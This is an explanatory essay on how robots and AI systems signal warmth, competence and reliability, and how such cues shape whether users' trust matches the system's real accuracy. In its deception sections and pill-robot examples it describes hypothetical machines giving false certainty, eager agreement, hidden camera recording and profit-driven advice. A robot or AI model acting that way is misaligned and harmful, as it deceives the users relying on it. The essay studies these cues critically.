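# How autonomous systems present warmth, competence and reliability, and what this does to user trust

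## Trust, trustworthiness and the signs a machine gives

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act with little or no human supervision. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for driverless cars, drones and healthcare robots. The term also fits software without a body, such as a chatbot or an AI agent that books a trip. Few users can inspect a system's code or test it on a thousand cases, so most judge it by what they can see and hear, such as a face, a tone of voice, a percentage on a screen or a product's name. Psychologists, engineers and designers study how these signs change people's trust, and whether that trust fits what the system can do.

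### A care robot and a pill

Suppose a robot brings an 80-year-old woman a tablet at home every evening. Its arm picks the tablet from a dispenser, a camera and an image classifier compare it with her prescription, and the robot rolls over to her chair. It then plays a message in a soft, friendly voice: "This is the right one, I'm sure." The same message plays every evening, including the three in every 100 when the tablet is wrong.

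The robot's trustworthiness depends on facts about it, including the three wrong tablets, the camera's weakness in dim light and the purpose its maker had in mind. The signs it gives are its voice and the sentence it says. The woman may believe that the robot never makes mistakes, and she acts by swallowing the tablet without reading the label. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A software update could cut the errors to one in a thousand, and she would hear no difference. A colder voice could weaken her belief even if the error rate stayed the same. She might believe the robot and still read the label because a mistake with heart medicine is serious, or doubt it and swallow the tablet anyway because she is tired and the print is small.

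Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, make much the same distinctions and add one between perceived trustworthiness (the user's assessment of the robot) and trust (her willingness to depend on it). Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, explain that engineers can program a system to be safe and reliable but cannot program trust, because trust is an impression that a person forms. People may therefore leave a well-engineered machine unused. Abeywickrama and colleagues likewise argue that a system has to be safe and that the person has to see that it is.

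### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when they are uncertain and have something to lose. This definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that joined research on trust between people to research on pilots and plant operators. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues call it the most common definition in work on human trust in AI, and adopt it partly because it fits a robot, a chatbot or a car equally well. Without uncertainty or something to lose, the question of trust would hardly come up, for example if a woman given tablets by a machine could recognise each one at a glance, or if the tablets were sweets.

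*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) set out an older definition that has shaped most of the field. It described trust between colleagues as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See kept the vulnerability but defined trust as an attitude rather than a willingness. They did so because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill all affect what people intend and do, and a researcher who treats the intention or the act as trust will confuse those influences with trust.

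Some philosophers reject the phrase "trust in AI". As Everett and colleagues report the argument, genuine trust depends on the other party's good will or response to commitments, and a machine has neither, so a person can only rely on it, as one relies on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is correct, whether people treat AI systems as social agents is a separate question for psychology. This reply seems sufficient for the study of presentation, which concerns what people feel and do when a machine has a kind voice. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust could also cover machines, since it requires only that the trusting person *perceive* the other party as acting with a will of its own.

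Trustworthiness means the qualities of a system that would justify trust, whether or not anyone perceives them. Engineers tend to break it into measurable parts. *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles* (Hoppe, Hagemann and colleagues, 2024) cites a German engineering association's list of ten: reliability, availability, maintainability, safety, security, privacy, usability, explainability, ethics and robustness. Social scientists often use the same word for a person's judgment of the system, so the two groups easily misunderstand each other.

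Schlicker and colleagues argue that a system's trustworthiness depends on both its characteristics and the standards of the person relying on it. They imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If two patients both require 90% accuracy, the program is in effect trustworthy for the one with light skin and untrustworthy for the one with dark skin. The user's skill also matters, because a program that is right 85% of the time may deserve the trust of a novice who is less accurate than that, but fall short of an expert's standards.

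### Reliance and calibration

Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, such as swallowing the tablet without checking it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Researchers measure trust mostly with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do. Overreliance means accepting the output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See use the terms "misuse" and "disuse". In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and put the benefits of automation at risk.

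Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how trustworthy it is. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and Lee and See call trust below it distrust. Calibrated trust does not by itself prevent misplaced reliance, as the pill robot shows. If the woman swallows every tablet, she overrelies on 3 evenings in 100, and if she sends every tablet back, she never overrelies but underrelies on the other 97. Even if her trust is perfectly calibrated, so that she expects about three errors in a hundred evenings, she may reasonably go on swallowing every tablet. She will then take the three wrong ones, unless she can tell which evenings they fall on.

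Lee and See describe three qualities that her trust lacks. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability; it is poor when a large change in capability changes trust only a little. Functional specificity means trusting each part of a system on its own record, so that she would not trust the robot to detect falls just because it recognizes pills well. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the system's capability changes from moment to moment, so that she would trust the robot less in dim light and more again in the morning. A sentence that is the same every evening cannot help her make these adjustments, but a display that changed with the quality of the camera image might.

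### Warmth and competence, ability and benevolence

Most research on what people look for in a machine draws on two sets of dimensions, both first developed to describe how people judge each other.

Warmth and competence come from the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues built in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002) to explain stereotypes of social groups in the United States. They reasoned that a person who meets a stranger wants to know what the stranger intends and whether the stranger can carry it out. Warmth is how people perceive the stranger's intent, and competence is how they perceive the stranger's capability. In their main questionnaire, the warmth words were tolerant, warm, good-natured and sincere, and the competence words were competent, confident, independent, competitive and intelligent. Including "confident" among the competence words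 means that a sure tone can count as a sign of skill before anyone has seen any skill.

The model treats the dimensions as separate, so mixed judgments are possible and, its authors argued, common. A stereotype may present elderly people as kind but incapable, and rich people as capable but cold. Fiske and colleagues linked each combination to an emotion:

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
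| High warmth | Pity | Admiration |
| Low warmth | Contempt | Envy |

A machine can also fall into a mixed cell, such as a charming chatbot that gets the arithmetic wrong or a curt diagnostic program that is nearly always right. It is much less clear whether the emotions carry over. Fiske and colleagues asked people how American society views groups such as housewives or migrant workers, and made clear that they did not want participants' own opinions. The study did not cover individual products that a person uses daily. Warmth here also means a quality people see in the other party, and Fiske and colleagues warn against confusing it with the affection people feel in return.

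Mayer and colleagues proposed that people at work judge each other's trustworthiness mainly by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is a set of skills within a specific domain, so a gifted analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is how much the other party seems to want to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is the perception that the other party keeps to principles the trusting person accepts. They use the example of a would-be mentor to show that someone can have some of these qualities without the others. A well-meaning mentor who doesn't know the organisation can damage a junior colleague's career, and one who has knowledge and principles but no attachment to the junior may put the company first when the junior admits a mistake.

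Lee and See translated these grounds for machines, into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone developed it). Side by side, the sets look like this:

| The user's question | Fiske and colleagues | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | In the pill robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it do the job? | Competence | Ability | Performance | Picks the right tablet |
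| Is it on my side? | Warmth | Benevolence | Purpose | Its maker built it for her health, not to sell more tablets |
| Does it work in a way I accept? | No separate dimension | Integrity | Process | Checks against the current prescription, not last month's |

The top row is a close fit. The middle row fits less closely than it appears to, because benevolence implies attachment to a particular person, and a voice that greets every customer in the same friendly way is warm without being attached to anyone. The profit clause is also hard to apply, since the company that chose the voice also sells the robot. Liao and Sundar (2022) deal with this in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* by attributing benevolence to the intentions behind the technology's creation. The stereotype content model has no separate dimension for integrity, although "sincere" on the warmth list covers part of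 it. Everett and colleagues instead distinguish performance trust from moral trust, which covers whether a system seems ethical and sincere. On their account, moral trust requires only that people judge the machine as if it had morals, not that it has any.

Reliability, meaning how consistently a system performs correctly, is the hardest quality to classify. Both Mayer and colleagues and Lee and See sorted an earlier list of trust factors by the management scholar Aneil Mishra, but they classified his "reliability" differently. For Mayer and colleagues, unreliability damages a person's perceived integrity. For Lee and See, reliability is part of performance, next to ability. Both readings make sense in their own setting, because a colleague who misses deadlines may be breaking promises, while a classifier that fails in dim light is only performing badly. But when a machine makes spoken promises,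 one wrong tablet can count against both its skill and its honesty. It is safer to treat reliability as a separate quality and to distinguish it from displayed reliability, which is what the system shows or says about its reliability. Predictability is not a substitute, because behavior can be predictably bad. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news, and a robot that brought the wrong tablet every evening would be just as predictable.

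### The channels of presentation

A cue is anything a person can perceive and use to judge a system's trustworthiness. Designers and sellers can place cues in at least six channels:

- Appearance: a designer can set the same camera behind a round face with large eyes or behind a bare metal plate.
- Voice: a speech program can produce one sentence in a soft, slow voice or in a flat synthetic one.
- Wording: Lee and See contrast "You should definitely do this" with "Perhaps you should do this".
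- Motion: a robot's arm can slow down as it nears a person's hand, or keep its speed until it stops.
- Confidence displays, which are statements, numbers, lights or gestures by which a system shows how sure it is: a screen can show "97%" beside the picture of a tablet.
- Names and marketing: Tesla sold a driver-assistance feature that needs an attentive driver under the name Autopilot.

The channels overlap. "I'm sure" is both wording and a display of confidence, and the voice saying it adds warmth to a claim about competence. Several channels also contribute to anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to a machine or designing a machine to invite this. People also pick up cues that nobody planned. Schlicker and colleagues mention a system's response time, a crash screen and a colleague's recommendation.

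Some of these cues are more closely tied to the machine's quality than others. An accuracy figure from an honest test depends on how the system performed. Schlicker and colleagues point out that a designer can make any system human-like, whatever its capabilities, so a face isn't evidence of performance. Liao and Sundar make the same point about an interface's surface look, which can shape trust while revealing nothing about the underlying model. The pill robot shows the problem, because its maker could have recorded the same kind words for a robot that was right half the time.

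### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use theory to work out when a sign could inform a user, but not how often real signs do. Requirements documents and published rules record what engineers, developers and regulators ask of a system, which may differ from how it behaves. Surveys record the qualities people report seeing in machines. Researchers need experiments with people to find out whether a changed voice or a stated doubt alters trust or reliance, and the results are most reliable for the task and participants studied in the laboratory. Experiments on models test whether training a model to sound warm also makes it less accurate. Records of deployed systems show what happened when real users had something to lose, but they usually lack a comparison group that would isolate the cause.

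## Theory: when a sign tells the user something true

A sign can inform a user only if it changes with something the user needs to know. The user can't tell from the pill robot's voice whether the tablet is the right one, because the voice sounds the same either way.

### From capability to display to reliance

Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, so that people would use automation where it works well and step in where it doesn't. For this, trust must be correct on average, but it also needs resolution and specificity, so that it changes with the differences between systems, and between a sharp camera image and a blurred one.

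Users can rarely observe such differences directly, so they depend on a display. According to Lee and See, people turn a display into trust by reasoning from evidence, placing the machine in a familiar category such as hospital equipment, or reacting emotionally. Emotional reactions may explain why, in early research on web pages, cool colours, a balanced layout or a formal photograph of the author raised trust despite having no obvious link to quality.

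Surface features can still be useful. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, the researchers varied the brightness of several information sources according to how reliable each source was, and participants gave the reliable ones more weight. Brightness is as superficial as a cool colour, but it helped here because the researchers had tied it to reliability.

Trust also affects what evidence people collect. Someone who distrusts a machine stops using it and sees little that could correct the distrust, while someone who trusts it highly checks it less often and can miss its faults. First impressions therefore matter a lot, and users form them before they have any record of the machine's performance. Lee and See advised designers to evaluate any human-like speech carefully, because a machine that talks like a partner may create false expectations. They also thought a simpler, less capable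 machine could sometimes be better, if people understand it well enough to rely on it at the right times.

### From a model's qualities to a user's judgment

Liao and Sundar's MATCH model begins with the attributes that make an AI model trustworthy, which are its ability, the benevolence of the intentions behind it, and the integrity of its process. Users see only cues to these attributes. The cues come from the content the AI generates, information about the AI model (such as test results or documentation), and the design of the interaction, including its look and medium. Even an accuracy figure is only a cue, because developers calculate it from test data and it only approximates the AI model's ability.

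The user then has to interpret the cue. Liao and Sundar borrow an idea from psychology, that people do this either systematically, by examining the information, or heuristically, by applying a rule of thumb. People who lack the ability or motivation to examine a cue tend to use a rule of thumb. They may trust a system because an authority has certified it, or assume that machines make fewer mistakes than people. Some treat the presence of an explanation as proof of competence, without considering its content.

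Liao and Sundar illustrate this with an imaginary app, HealthChecker, which suggests diagnoses to a patient called Eric and to his doctor, Jessie. Jessie can compare a suggested diagnosis with her own. Eric can't, and he may trust the app more just because it confirms what he already suspected. He also likes its sleek design and its chatbot, neither of which indicates whether the diagnosis is correct. So the same screen may lead Jessie to trust the app about as much as she should and Eric to trust it too much.

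On this account, a good cue has to meet three conditions:

- Truthfulness: the maker uses it without intending to deceive.
- Relevance: it reflects the model's ability, intentions or process.
- Calibration: it leads the intended users to a level of trust that matches the attribute it reflects.

Relevance arguably comes first, because the other conditions can't make up for its absence. If a system's kind voice is unrelated to its error rate, the maker's good intentions and the user's careful listening won't connect the two.

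Relevant cues can be model-intrinsic or model-extrinsic. Intrinsic cues come from the model or its development, and include its outputs, performance figures and explanations. Extrinsic cues come from outside sources, such as other users' reviews, audit records or a regulator's findings. An extrinsic cue can be more useful to someone like Eric, who can't assess a diagnosis but can see how his doctor rated it. Irrelevant cues are often unavoidable, since a chatbot has to use some tone. Liao and Sundar suggest making these cues less prominent while users form their first judgments, or telling users, for instance, that the attractive design came from a template.

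A researcher can test calibration by making the model better or worse and checking whether users' trust rises or falls with it. If trust is the same for both versions, the cue has failed. Such tests take a lot of work, so Liao and Sundar offer a substitute. A cue will probably pass if its users are able and motivated to examine it, or if it doesn't trigger unfounded rules of thumb. But someone must then decide which rules of thumb are well founded, which is much of what the test would have shown. In the HealthChecker example, Liao and Sundar count trust in a certificate from the company's own review board as well founded. This seems generous, because the board belongs to the company that makes the app, and its certificate is weak evidence unless the board sometimes refuses to grant one.

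### Where the reading of a cue goes wrong

*Towards Warranted Trust* (Schlicker and Langer, 2021) starts from research on how people judge one another. People cannot see a stranger's extraversion, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model" compares two things about each cue, how strongly it correlates with the hidden quality (its validity) and how much weight the observer gives it (its use). Judgments are more accurate when the two match more closely.

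Schlicker and Langer applied this to machines, drawing also on a model of personality judgment, and named four conditions that must all hold for a cue to be useful. The cue must be relevant, their term for valid, and it must be available. The user must then detect it and utilise it properly. If the pill robot calculates a score for the quality of its camera image, and the score falls before most mistakes, the score is relevant. But the maker may never show it to the user, or may show it in pale grey where she won't notice it. If she does notice "0.62" beside the tablet, she may take it for the dose.

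In the later version of their model, Schlicker and colleagues give reasons to expect that people will weigh cues poorly. Laypeople's judgments of a system seem to depend more on a few experiences of their own than on large-scale tests, and an early error counts for more than the same error later. People also look for different cues. Someone who cares about privacy may read the terms and conditions that another person accepts unread.

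Schlicker and colleagues also describe how people pass judgments about a system to one another. For example, a designer tests a system and reports a figure to a certifier, who issues a label. The label convinces a manager, who passes on their enthusiasm to the employees. Schlicker and colleagues call the reports and labels secondary cues, and these save other people much of the work of assessing the system themselves. But each person selects what to pass on and judges by standards that the next person may not share, so an extrinsic cue is only as good as the assessment behind it. A contented colleague, for instance, may just be easier to please. Some secondary cues are deliberately false, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Schlicker and colleagues cite.

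### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows what makes a sign relevant. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right and 300 wrong. It says "I am sure" with 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A user will then hear the phrase with 560 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so an answer that comes with it has an 82% chance of being right (560 out of 680). Of the 320 answers without the phrase, 140 are right, or 44%.

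The same calculation for two other signs gives very different results:

| Sign | Share of right answers that carry it | Share of wrong answers that carry it | Chance of a right answer when present | Chance of a right answer when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am sure" | 80% | 40% | 82% | 44% |
| Friendly tone | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Eager agreement with the user | 60% | 90% | 61% | 90% |

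The odds of a right answer begin at 7 to 3, and Bayes' rule multiplies them by the ratio of the first percentage to the second. "I am sure" has a ratio of 2, which makes the odds 14 to 3. The friendly tone has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds, however often the user hears it. Eager agreement has a ratio of two thirds, so it should make the user more doubtful, although it may well feel like support. In this example, the user should be most reassured when the system doesn't agree eagerly.

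Even the informative phrase reduces mistakes only modestly. A user who accepts every answer makes 300 mistakes, while one who accepts only the answers that come with "I am sure" makes 260, by accepting 120 wrong answers and rejecting 140 correct ones. The phrase is more useful if the user can check the 320 answers without the phrase instead of rejecting them, because checking them catches 180 of the 300 errors.

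Users can also get the ratio wrong. Someone who believes that a friendly tone is twice as common with right answers as with wrong ones will expect 82% accuracy on hearing it, when the true figure is still 70%. Overlapping cues can make users overconfident too. If a spoken "I am sure" and a green light both come from the same internal score, a user who treats them as separate evidence will multiply the odds twice.

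The example concerns single answers, whereas Liao and Sundar's conditions mostly concern the model as a whole. A published accuracy of 70% is highly relevant to deciding whether to use the system, but it can't help anyone pick out the 300 wrong answers, and neither can a standard warning under every reply. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue that countering overtrust by lowering people's trust in general will also reduce their reliance on right answers, so users need to be able to notice reasons not to rely on the system in a particular case. They suggest treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that a person can have plenty of both, using a system gladly while watching for its errors. They admit that researchers have done little to test this idea, but it fits the arithmetic in the example, where users can learn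 something from a sign's absence as well as its presence.

### Why easily copied signs lose their value

Makers have an interest in changing the ratios above. If users trust answers that come with "I am sure", a maker can increase sales by having the system say it more often. Suppose the phrase now accompanies 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Answers with the phrase are then right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for all answers, but users who learned its old meaning will still expect 82%. Once they notice the gap, they may stop believing the phrase from any system, including one whose maker uses it carefully.

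Signalling theory, which biologists and economists use to study communication between parties with conflicting interests, holds that a sign can resist this only if it costs more to those who lack the quality than to those who have it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the maker of the pill robot promises to pay €100 for every wrong tablet. Over 100 evenings, the promise would cost the maker €300 if the robot made three errors, and €5,000 if it was wrong half the time. If the promise brings in an extra €1,000 of sales, only the maker of the better robot gains by offering it. A recording of a kind voice costs both makers the same, so customers can't use it to tell the robots apart.

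Liao and Sundar apply the theory by urging the industry to prefer "expensive" cues, such as thorough documentation, audit trails and certification by established review boards. They define expense as any investment needed to present a cue believably. This definition omits part of the original idea, which is that expense deters deception only if it is harder to bear for the maker of a bad system, as it would be with a demanding outside audit. A rich company with a poor product can still pay for beautiful documentation. An expensive cue may also be less relevant than a less expensive one. In the HealthChecker example, the accuracy figure is among the least expensive cues and the customisation feature among the most expensive, yet an honest accuracy figure tells the user more about whether the diagnoses are correct. Liao and Sundar also warn that expensive cues could shut out smaller firms.

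Signs that take little effort to produce can still be informative where users find out what happened and remember it. A weather app that shows "certain to stay dry" loses credibility the first time it rains. The woman with the pill robot may never learn that Tuesday's tablet was the wrong one, so the robot's "I'm sure" can keep convincing her for years.

### Does displayed warmth deceive?

Some critics of social robots argue that warmth misleads users, which is a stronger charge than that it is uninformative. In *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues proposed "honest anthropomorphism" as one of five principles for protecting privacy around home robots. Their best-known example of dishonesty is a robot that turns its eyes away from a person while a hidden camera keeps recording. In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), Leong and Selinger developed a taxonomy of dishonest anthropomorphism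 and the harms it can cause. They argue that human-like features trigger automatic expectations, for example that someone who looks away has stopped watching. A machine with capacities that no human has can easily violate these expectations, so Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), argues that the debate has mixed up different things. He defines robotic deception as the use of a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, where this serves some ulterior end of the robot or of a third party. He then divides it by what the signal is about:

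- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. The pill robot might announce that its user needs another course of tablets when she doesn't, because its maker sells them.
- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. The robot might say that it was worried about her all afternoon.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity that the robot has, as the averted eyes do.

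By this definition, the three wrong tablets in every hundred are mistakes and not deception. But if the maker knows about them and chose the words "I'm sure" to discourage customers from sending tablets back, the sentence does deceive. (How people judge the three types is an empirical matter, and a study that AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes tested them in medical, cleaning and retail settings.)

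Danaher's most disputed claim is that superficial state deception is usually not deception. The sociologist Sherry Turkle holds that simulated feeling is never feeling. Danaher replies that nobody has direct access to anyone else's feelings. His partner can judge his love only by how he behaves, and he sees no good reason to apply a stricter test to a robot. He argues that if a robot consistently and completely behaves as though it cares, people are justified in treating the care as genuine for ethical purposes. He calls this view ethical behaviourism and presents it as a claim about evidence, not about what robots are like inside. Under this view, people need not believe every display. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, and affectionate words count for little if the robot otherwise works against its user's interests.

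The argument is a good reply to anyone who claims to know that a robot's display is false merely because a robot produced it, but it leaves out what people know about where the display came from. A dog's whimper is evidence of pain partly because dogs in pain whimper more than comfortable dogs. If a maker recorded "I was worried about you" to play at six o'clock whatever happens, the ratio is 1, as it was for the friendly tone, and a listener who knows this has a good reason to discount the words. Danaher can answer that a wider range of behaviour would expose the recording. That answer works for a crude robot, but it works less well for a system whose makers have designed or trained all of its behaviour to seem caring, because its behaviour would then be consistent too.

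Defenders of warm machines often reply that users know they are dealing with a machine. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes the human qualities that users attribute to a robot from the human-like features that developers design into it. A designer can add a tender voice without any user concluding that the robot has feelings. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose argument Danaher reports, go further and argue that emotional cues produce immediate reactions that help two parties coordinate, and that these reactions don't depend on any false belief.

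This reply answers Turkle's worry better than it answers the worry about reliance. The woman with the pill robot may know that it feels nothing and still take its calm voice as a sign that it has checked the tablet properly. Knowing that it is a machine wouldn't correct a false belief about its accuracy. Damiano and Dumouchel's point can also support the other side. If warmth affects people without working through their beliefs, reminding them that they are talking to a machine may not stop it from influencing what they do. This influence could be harmful even if "deception" is the wrong word for it.

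Another defence appeals to benefits. The philosophers Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, also in Danaher's account, compare robots to a friend who reads a bad poem and remarks that the poet must have put a lot of work into it. Social life depends on such evasions, and Isaac and Bridewell accept deception by robots where it serves a greater good. A soothing voice may help a frightened patient to take medicine she needs. But we must also count the harm the same voice does, including any wrong tablets she would otherwise have questioned, and ask who benefits. Danaher calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man woos a woman with letters that another man has written. A company is usually behind the robot's kind words, and its interests may differ from the user's. The benefits of kindness also don't justify a claim of certainty, since the robot could just as gently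 ask the patient to check the label because the light is poor.

Danaher objects much more strongly to hidden state deception, which he regards as a form of betrayal. He uses the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Makers market some robots as companions or carers, and the robots' warm behaviour helps create a thick relation, so secretly using them against their owners wrongs the owners in a way that ordinary data collection does not. Coggins (2025) argues that people cannot be friends with robots because friendship requires honest communication of biographical information, which robots cannot provide.

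The case for a duty of loyalty may not depend on who is right about friendship. A swindler who fakes affection to rob a widow does something worse than a burglar does, because the affection is false. A company that invites trust by giving its product a caring manner can likewise owe the user loyalty whether or not the product cares about anyone. Danaher, by contrast, believes that the special harm is hard to explain unless the robot's warmth is genuine. He mentions the fiduciary duties that bind lawyers to their clients as a possible legal model, though he thinks they cover too few relationships at present and would have to be extended.

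### What theory leaves open

To find out whether a product uses a friendly tone equally often in right and wrong answers, someone has to collect answers known to be right or wrong and count how many of each are friendly. A warm manner might be a relevant cue across the market if companies that spend more on a pleasant voice also spend more on testing, but signalling theory shows only that nothing forces them to.

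The effect on users is just as uncertain. A friendly voice could make people check less, or it could put them on their guard. Lee and See found that photographs on websites struck some people as manipulative. We also can't determine by argument alone how much a reminder that the speaker is a machine weakens the effect. Any measured ratio applies to one version of a system used for one kind of task, so an update that changes the wording or the error rate can make the ratio wrong.

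## Requirements engineering: making warmth and reliability testable

Developers of a care robot have to choose its voice, even though the question of whether a friendly voice makes people check less can't be settled by theory. In a well-run project, that choice begins as a requirement, a written statement of what a system must do or a quality it must have. Engineers collect requirements in a specification, which describes the system in enough detail for one team to build it and another to check the result. A requirement is functional if it states what the system must do, such as "Bring the tablet at six", and non-functional if it concerns quality or manner, such as speed, safety or a friendly tone.

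A specification states what designers want. It shows how the machine affects its users only if a requirement names a test on people and somebody runs that test.

### Why "shall seem trustworthy" is a poor requirement

Suppose the pill robot's specification includes the requirement "The robot shall seem trustworthy." A tester wouldn't know whom to ask, when to ask them, or what answer would count as a failure. The maker could also meet the requirement by hiring a better voice actor, without reducing the error rate. A tester could check "The robot shall bring the wrong tablet on no more than 3 evenings in 1,000" by counting the evenings with a wrong tablet, though that limit may be too strict or too lax.

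People often cope well with vague instructions, so it is easy to overlook how little a machine can get from them. Abeywickrama and colleagues give an example from the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. Learner drivers spend much of their training on what such phrases mean in particular situations. A self-driving car needs the same knowledge in a form it can compute. Similarly, a robot that has to be "reassuring" needs a computable description of what that means in particular situations.

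If a system must be safe and people must also be able to see that it is, the specification needs at least two kinds of test, one of the machine and one of people's judgment of it, because a system can pass one and fail the other. Like Lee and See, Abeywickrama and colleagues aim for calibrated trust, so the requirement cannot be to maximize trust.

Engineers are much better equipped for the first kind of test. Hoppe and colleagues write that methods for making brakes or software reliable are well established. They add that the assumption that such technical qualities will affect users' trust is often left implicit, and that it often remains unclear how to check it. Their example is an imaginary passenger whose autonomous car is driving past many children and elderly people. A skin sensor shows that she is stressed. The car tells her that it has found no risk and is keeping to the speed limit,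 but she stays stressed.

The car has met its technical requirements, yet its explanation hasn't helped. Hoppe and colleagues suggest letting the passenger ask for more caution, so that the car can slow down or explain why slowing down wouldn't make the journey safer. This seems better than requiring the car to keep passengers calm, because a car with bad brakes might meet that requirement by playing soothing music when its passengers ought to be worried.

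*A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, by Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, reviewed 128 works and found no widely accepted list of trustworthiness characteristics for autonomous systems that included ways to measure them. It proposes two main qualities: ability, which is whether the system dependably does what its makers intend, and assessability, which is whether the people concerned can judge this for themselves. In its example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the measures of reliability are the average time between failures and the rate at which the machine gets stuck. The measure of explainability is a score for how well users understand the machine's messages, such as one explaining why it returned to its dock.

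Like Liao and Sundar, Máté and colleagues treat benevolence as a matter of the designers' intent, so their scheme has no obvious place for a friendly voice. Users could assess that intent if the makers were open about it.

Another approach starts from users' worries. Rambert and Rychkova, in *Implications of Trust in Cyber-Physical Systems Design*, studied a planned emergency app for elderly people that would detect falls through a smartwatch and call for help unless the user cancelled the alert. Prospective users wondered whether help would come when they felt unwell, and they and their caregivers worried about whether the device would be charged. For each worry, Rambert and Rychkova ask engineers to write down which property of the system they assume will settle it, and then to derive a requirement from that assumption. They found 11 assumptions behind the app's existing design. These may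 still be wrong, and Rambert and Rychkova left evaluation with users for later, but writing the assumptions down gives later testers something definite to check.

### NFR4TRUST: a catalogue for socially assistive robots

Socially assistive robots help people mainly through social interaction, for example by coaching a patient through exercises. Costa, Jeronimo and colleagues (2023), in *On The Quest of Trust Requirements for Socially Assistive Robots*, found no existing catalogue of trust requirements for these robots and built one for robots with human-like features. They called it NFR4TRUST, for "non-functional requirements for trust".

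They began with a literature search, which they describe as non-systematic. From three earlier classifications of trust factors and a set of design guidelines, they drew up a list of 30 factors concerning the human, the robot and the environment. They then matched 19 of these to twelve properties typical of socially assistive robots. Adding privacy and safety gave them 14 primary requirements:

- appearance/anthropomorphism, communication, emotion, personality and intentionality
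- sophistication of interaction, socially situated learning and human-oriented perception
- privacy and safety
- role of the robot, task/context, user modelling and user populations

Breaking these down into finer ones brought the total to 125.

The catalogue's main diagram is a softgoal interdependency graph, a standard notation in requirements engineering. A softgoal is a goal without a sharp line between success and failure, such as "good appearance". The graph divides each softgoal into smaller ones, links these to design decisions that help or hurt them, and records side effects between goals. Costa and colleagues marked appearance as helping personality, human-oriented perception and intentionality, but marked its effects on emotion, safety, the robot's role and user populations as "unknown". Designers of warm robots would particularly want to know the effect on emotion.

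The graph comes with specification cards, each containing a definition and a list of attributes. Some also cite the literature behind them. The card on physical characteristics covers features such as the robot's face, size, apparent age and type of edges, which should fit its abilities, context and task without giving users exaggerated expectations. This requirement is the catalogue's clearest protection against overtrust. Costa and colleagues define trust as the user's belief that the robot will behave predictably, effectively and securely. Most of the other cards describe ways to support that belief but include little about whether it is correct.

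Warmth has no card of its own. A developer who wanted a warm robot would have to assemble it from several places, and would find reliability in an unexpected one:

| Primary requirement | Attributes on the card | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Emotional postures, facial expressions, emotional intelligence | Warmth |
| Personality | Adaptability | Warmth |
| Appearance/anthropomorphism | Functional capabilities, physical characteristics | Warmth, and expectations of competence |
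| Communication | Feedback, mode of communication, reliability, accuracy, proximity, turn-taking | Warmth and displayed reliability |

Placing reliability under communication makes some sense in a catalogue about trust, because users learn about a robot's reliability largely from what it tells them. But the card could mean that the robot's messages always arrive, that they are true, or that they describe its error rate accurately. The pill robot plays "I'm sure" every evening, so it would satisfy only the first reading.

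Costa and colleagues tried out the catalogue by using it to design an application in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, helps patients with arm exercises. They interviewed two senior experts, revised the catalogue, and then interviewed six more. Four of these eight experts came from requirements engineering and four from human-robot interaction. Twenty volunteers from requirements engineering, including graduate students, answered a questionnaire. Most found the requirements relevant and the links between them adequate, although only 40% had a good understanding of human-robot interaction.

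Requirements engineers mostly found the catalogue easy to understand, which they attributed to already knowing its notation. The robotics experts liked the content but disliked how the graph presented it. The specialists also asked for the catalogue to include empathy, the robot's gender and cultural issues. It already had cards for emotion and personality but still lacked empathy, which suggests how hard it is to cover warmth by listing its parts.

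The evaluation measured how useful experts and students thought the catalogue was. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the effort of applying it to a real project is still unclear. They did not test whether using the catalogue to design the NAO application increased patients' trust or made it more accurate. The published card for "user populations" also mistakenly repeats the definition of communication word for word. For now, the catalogue is best used as a checklist for discussion. A team would still have to turn each item into something a tester could measure.

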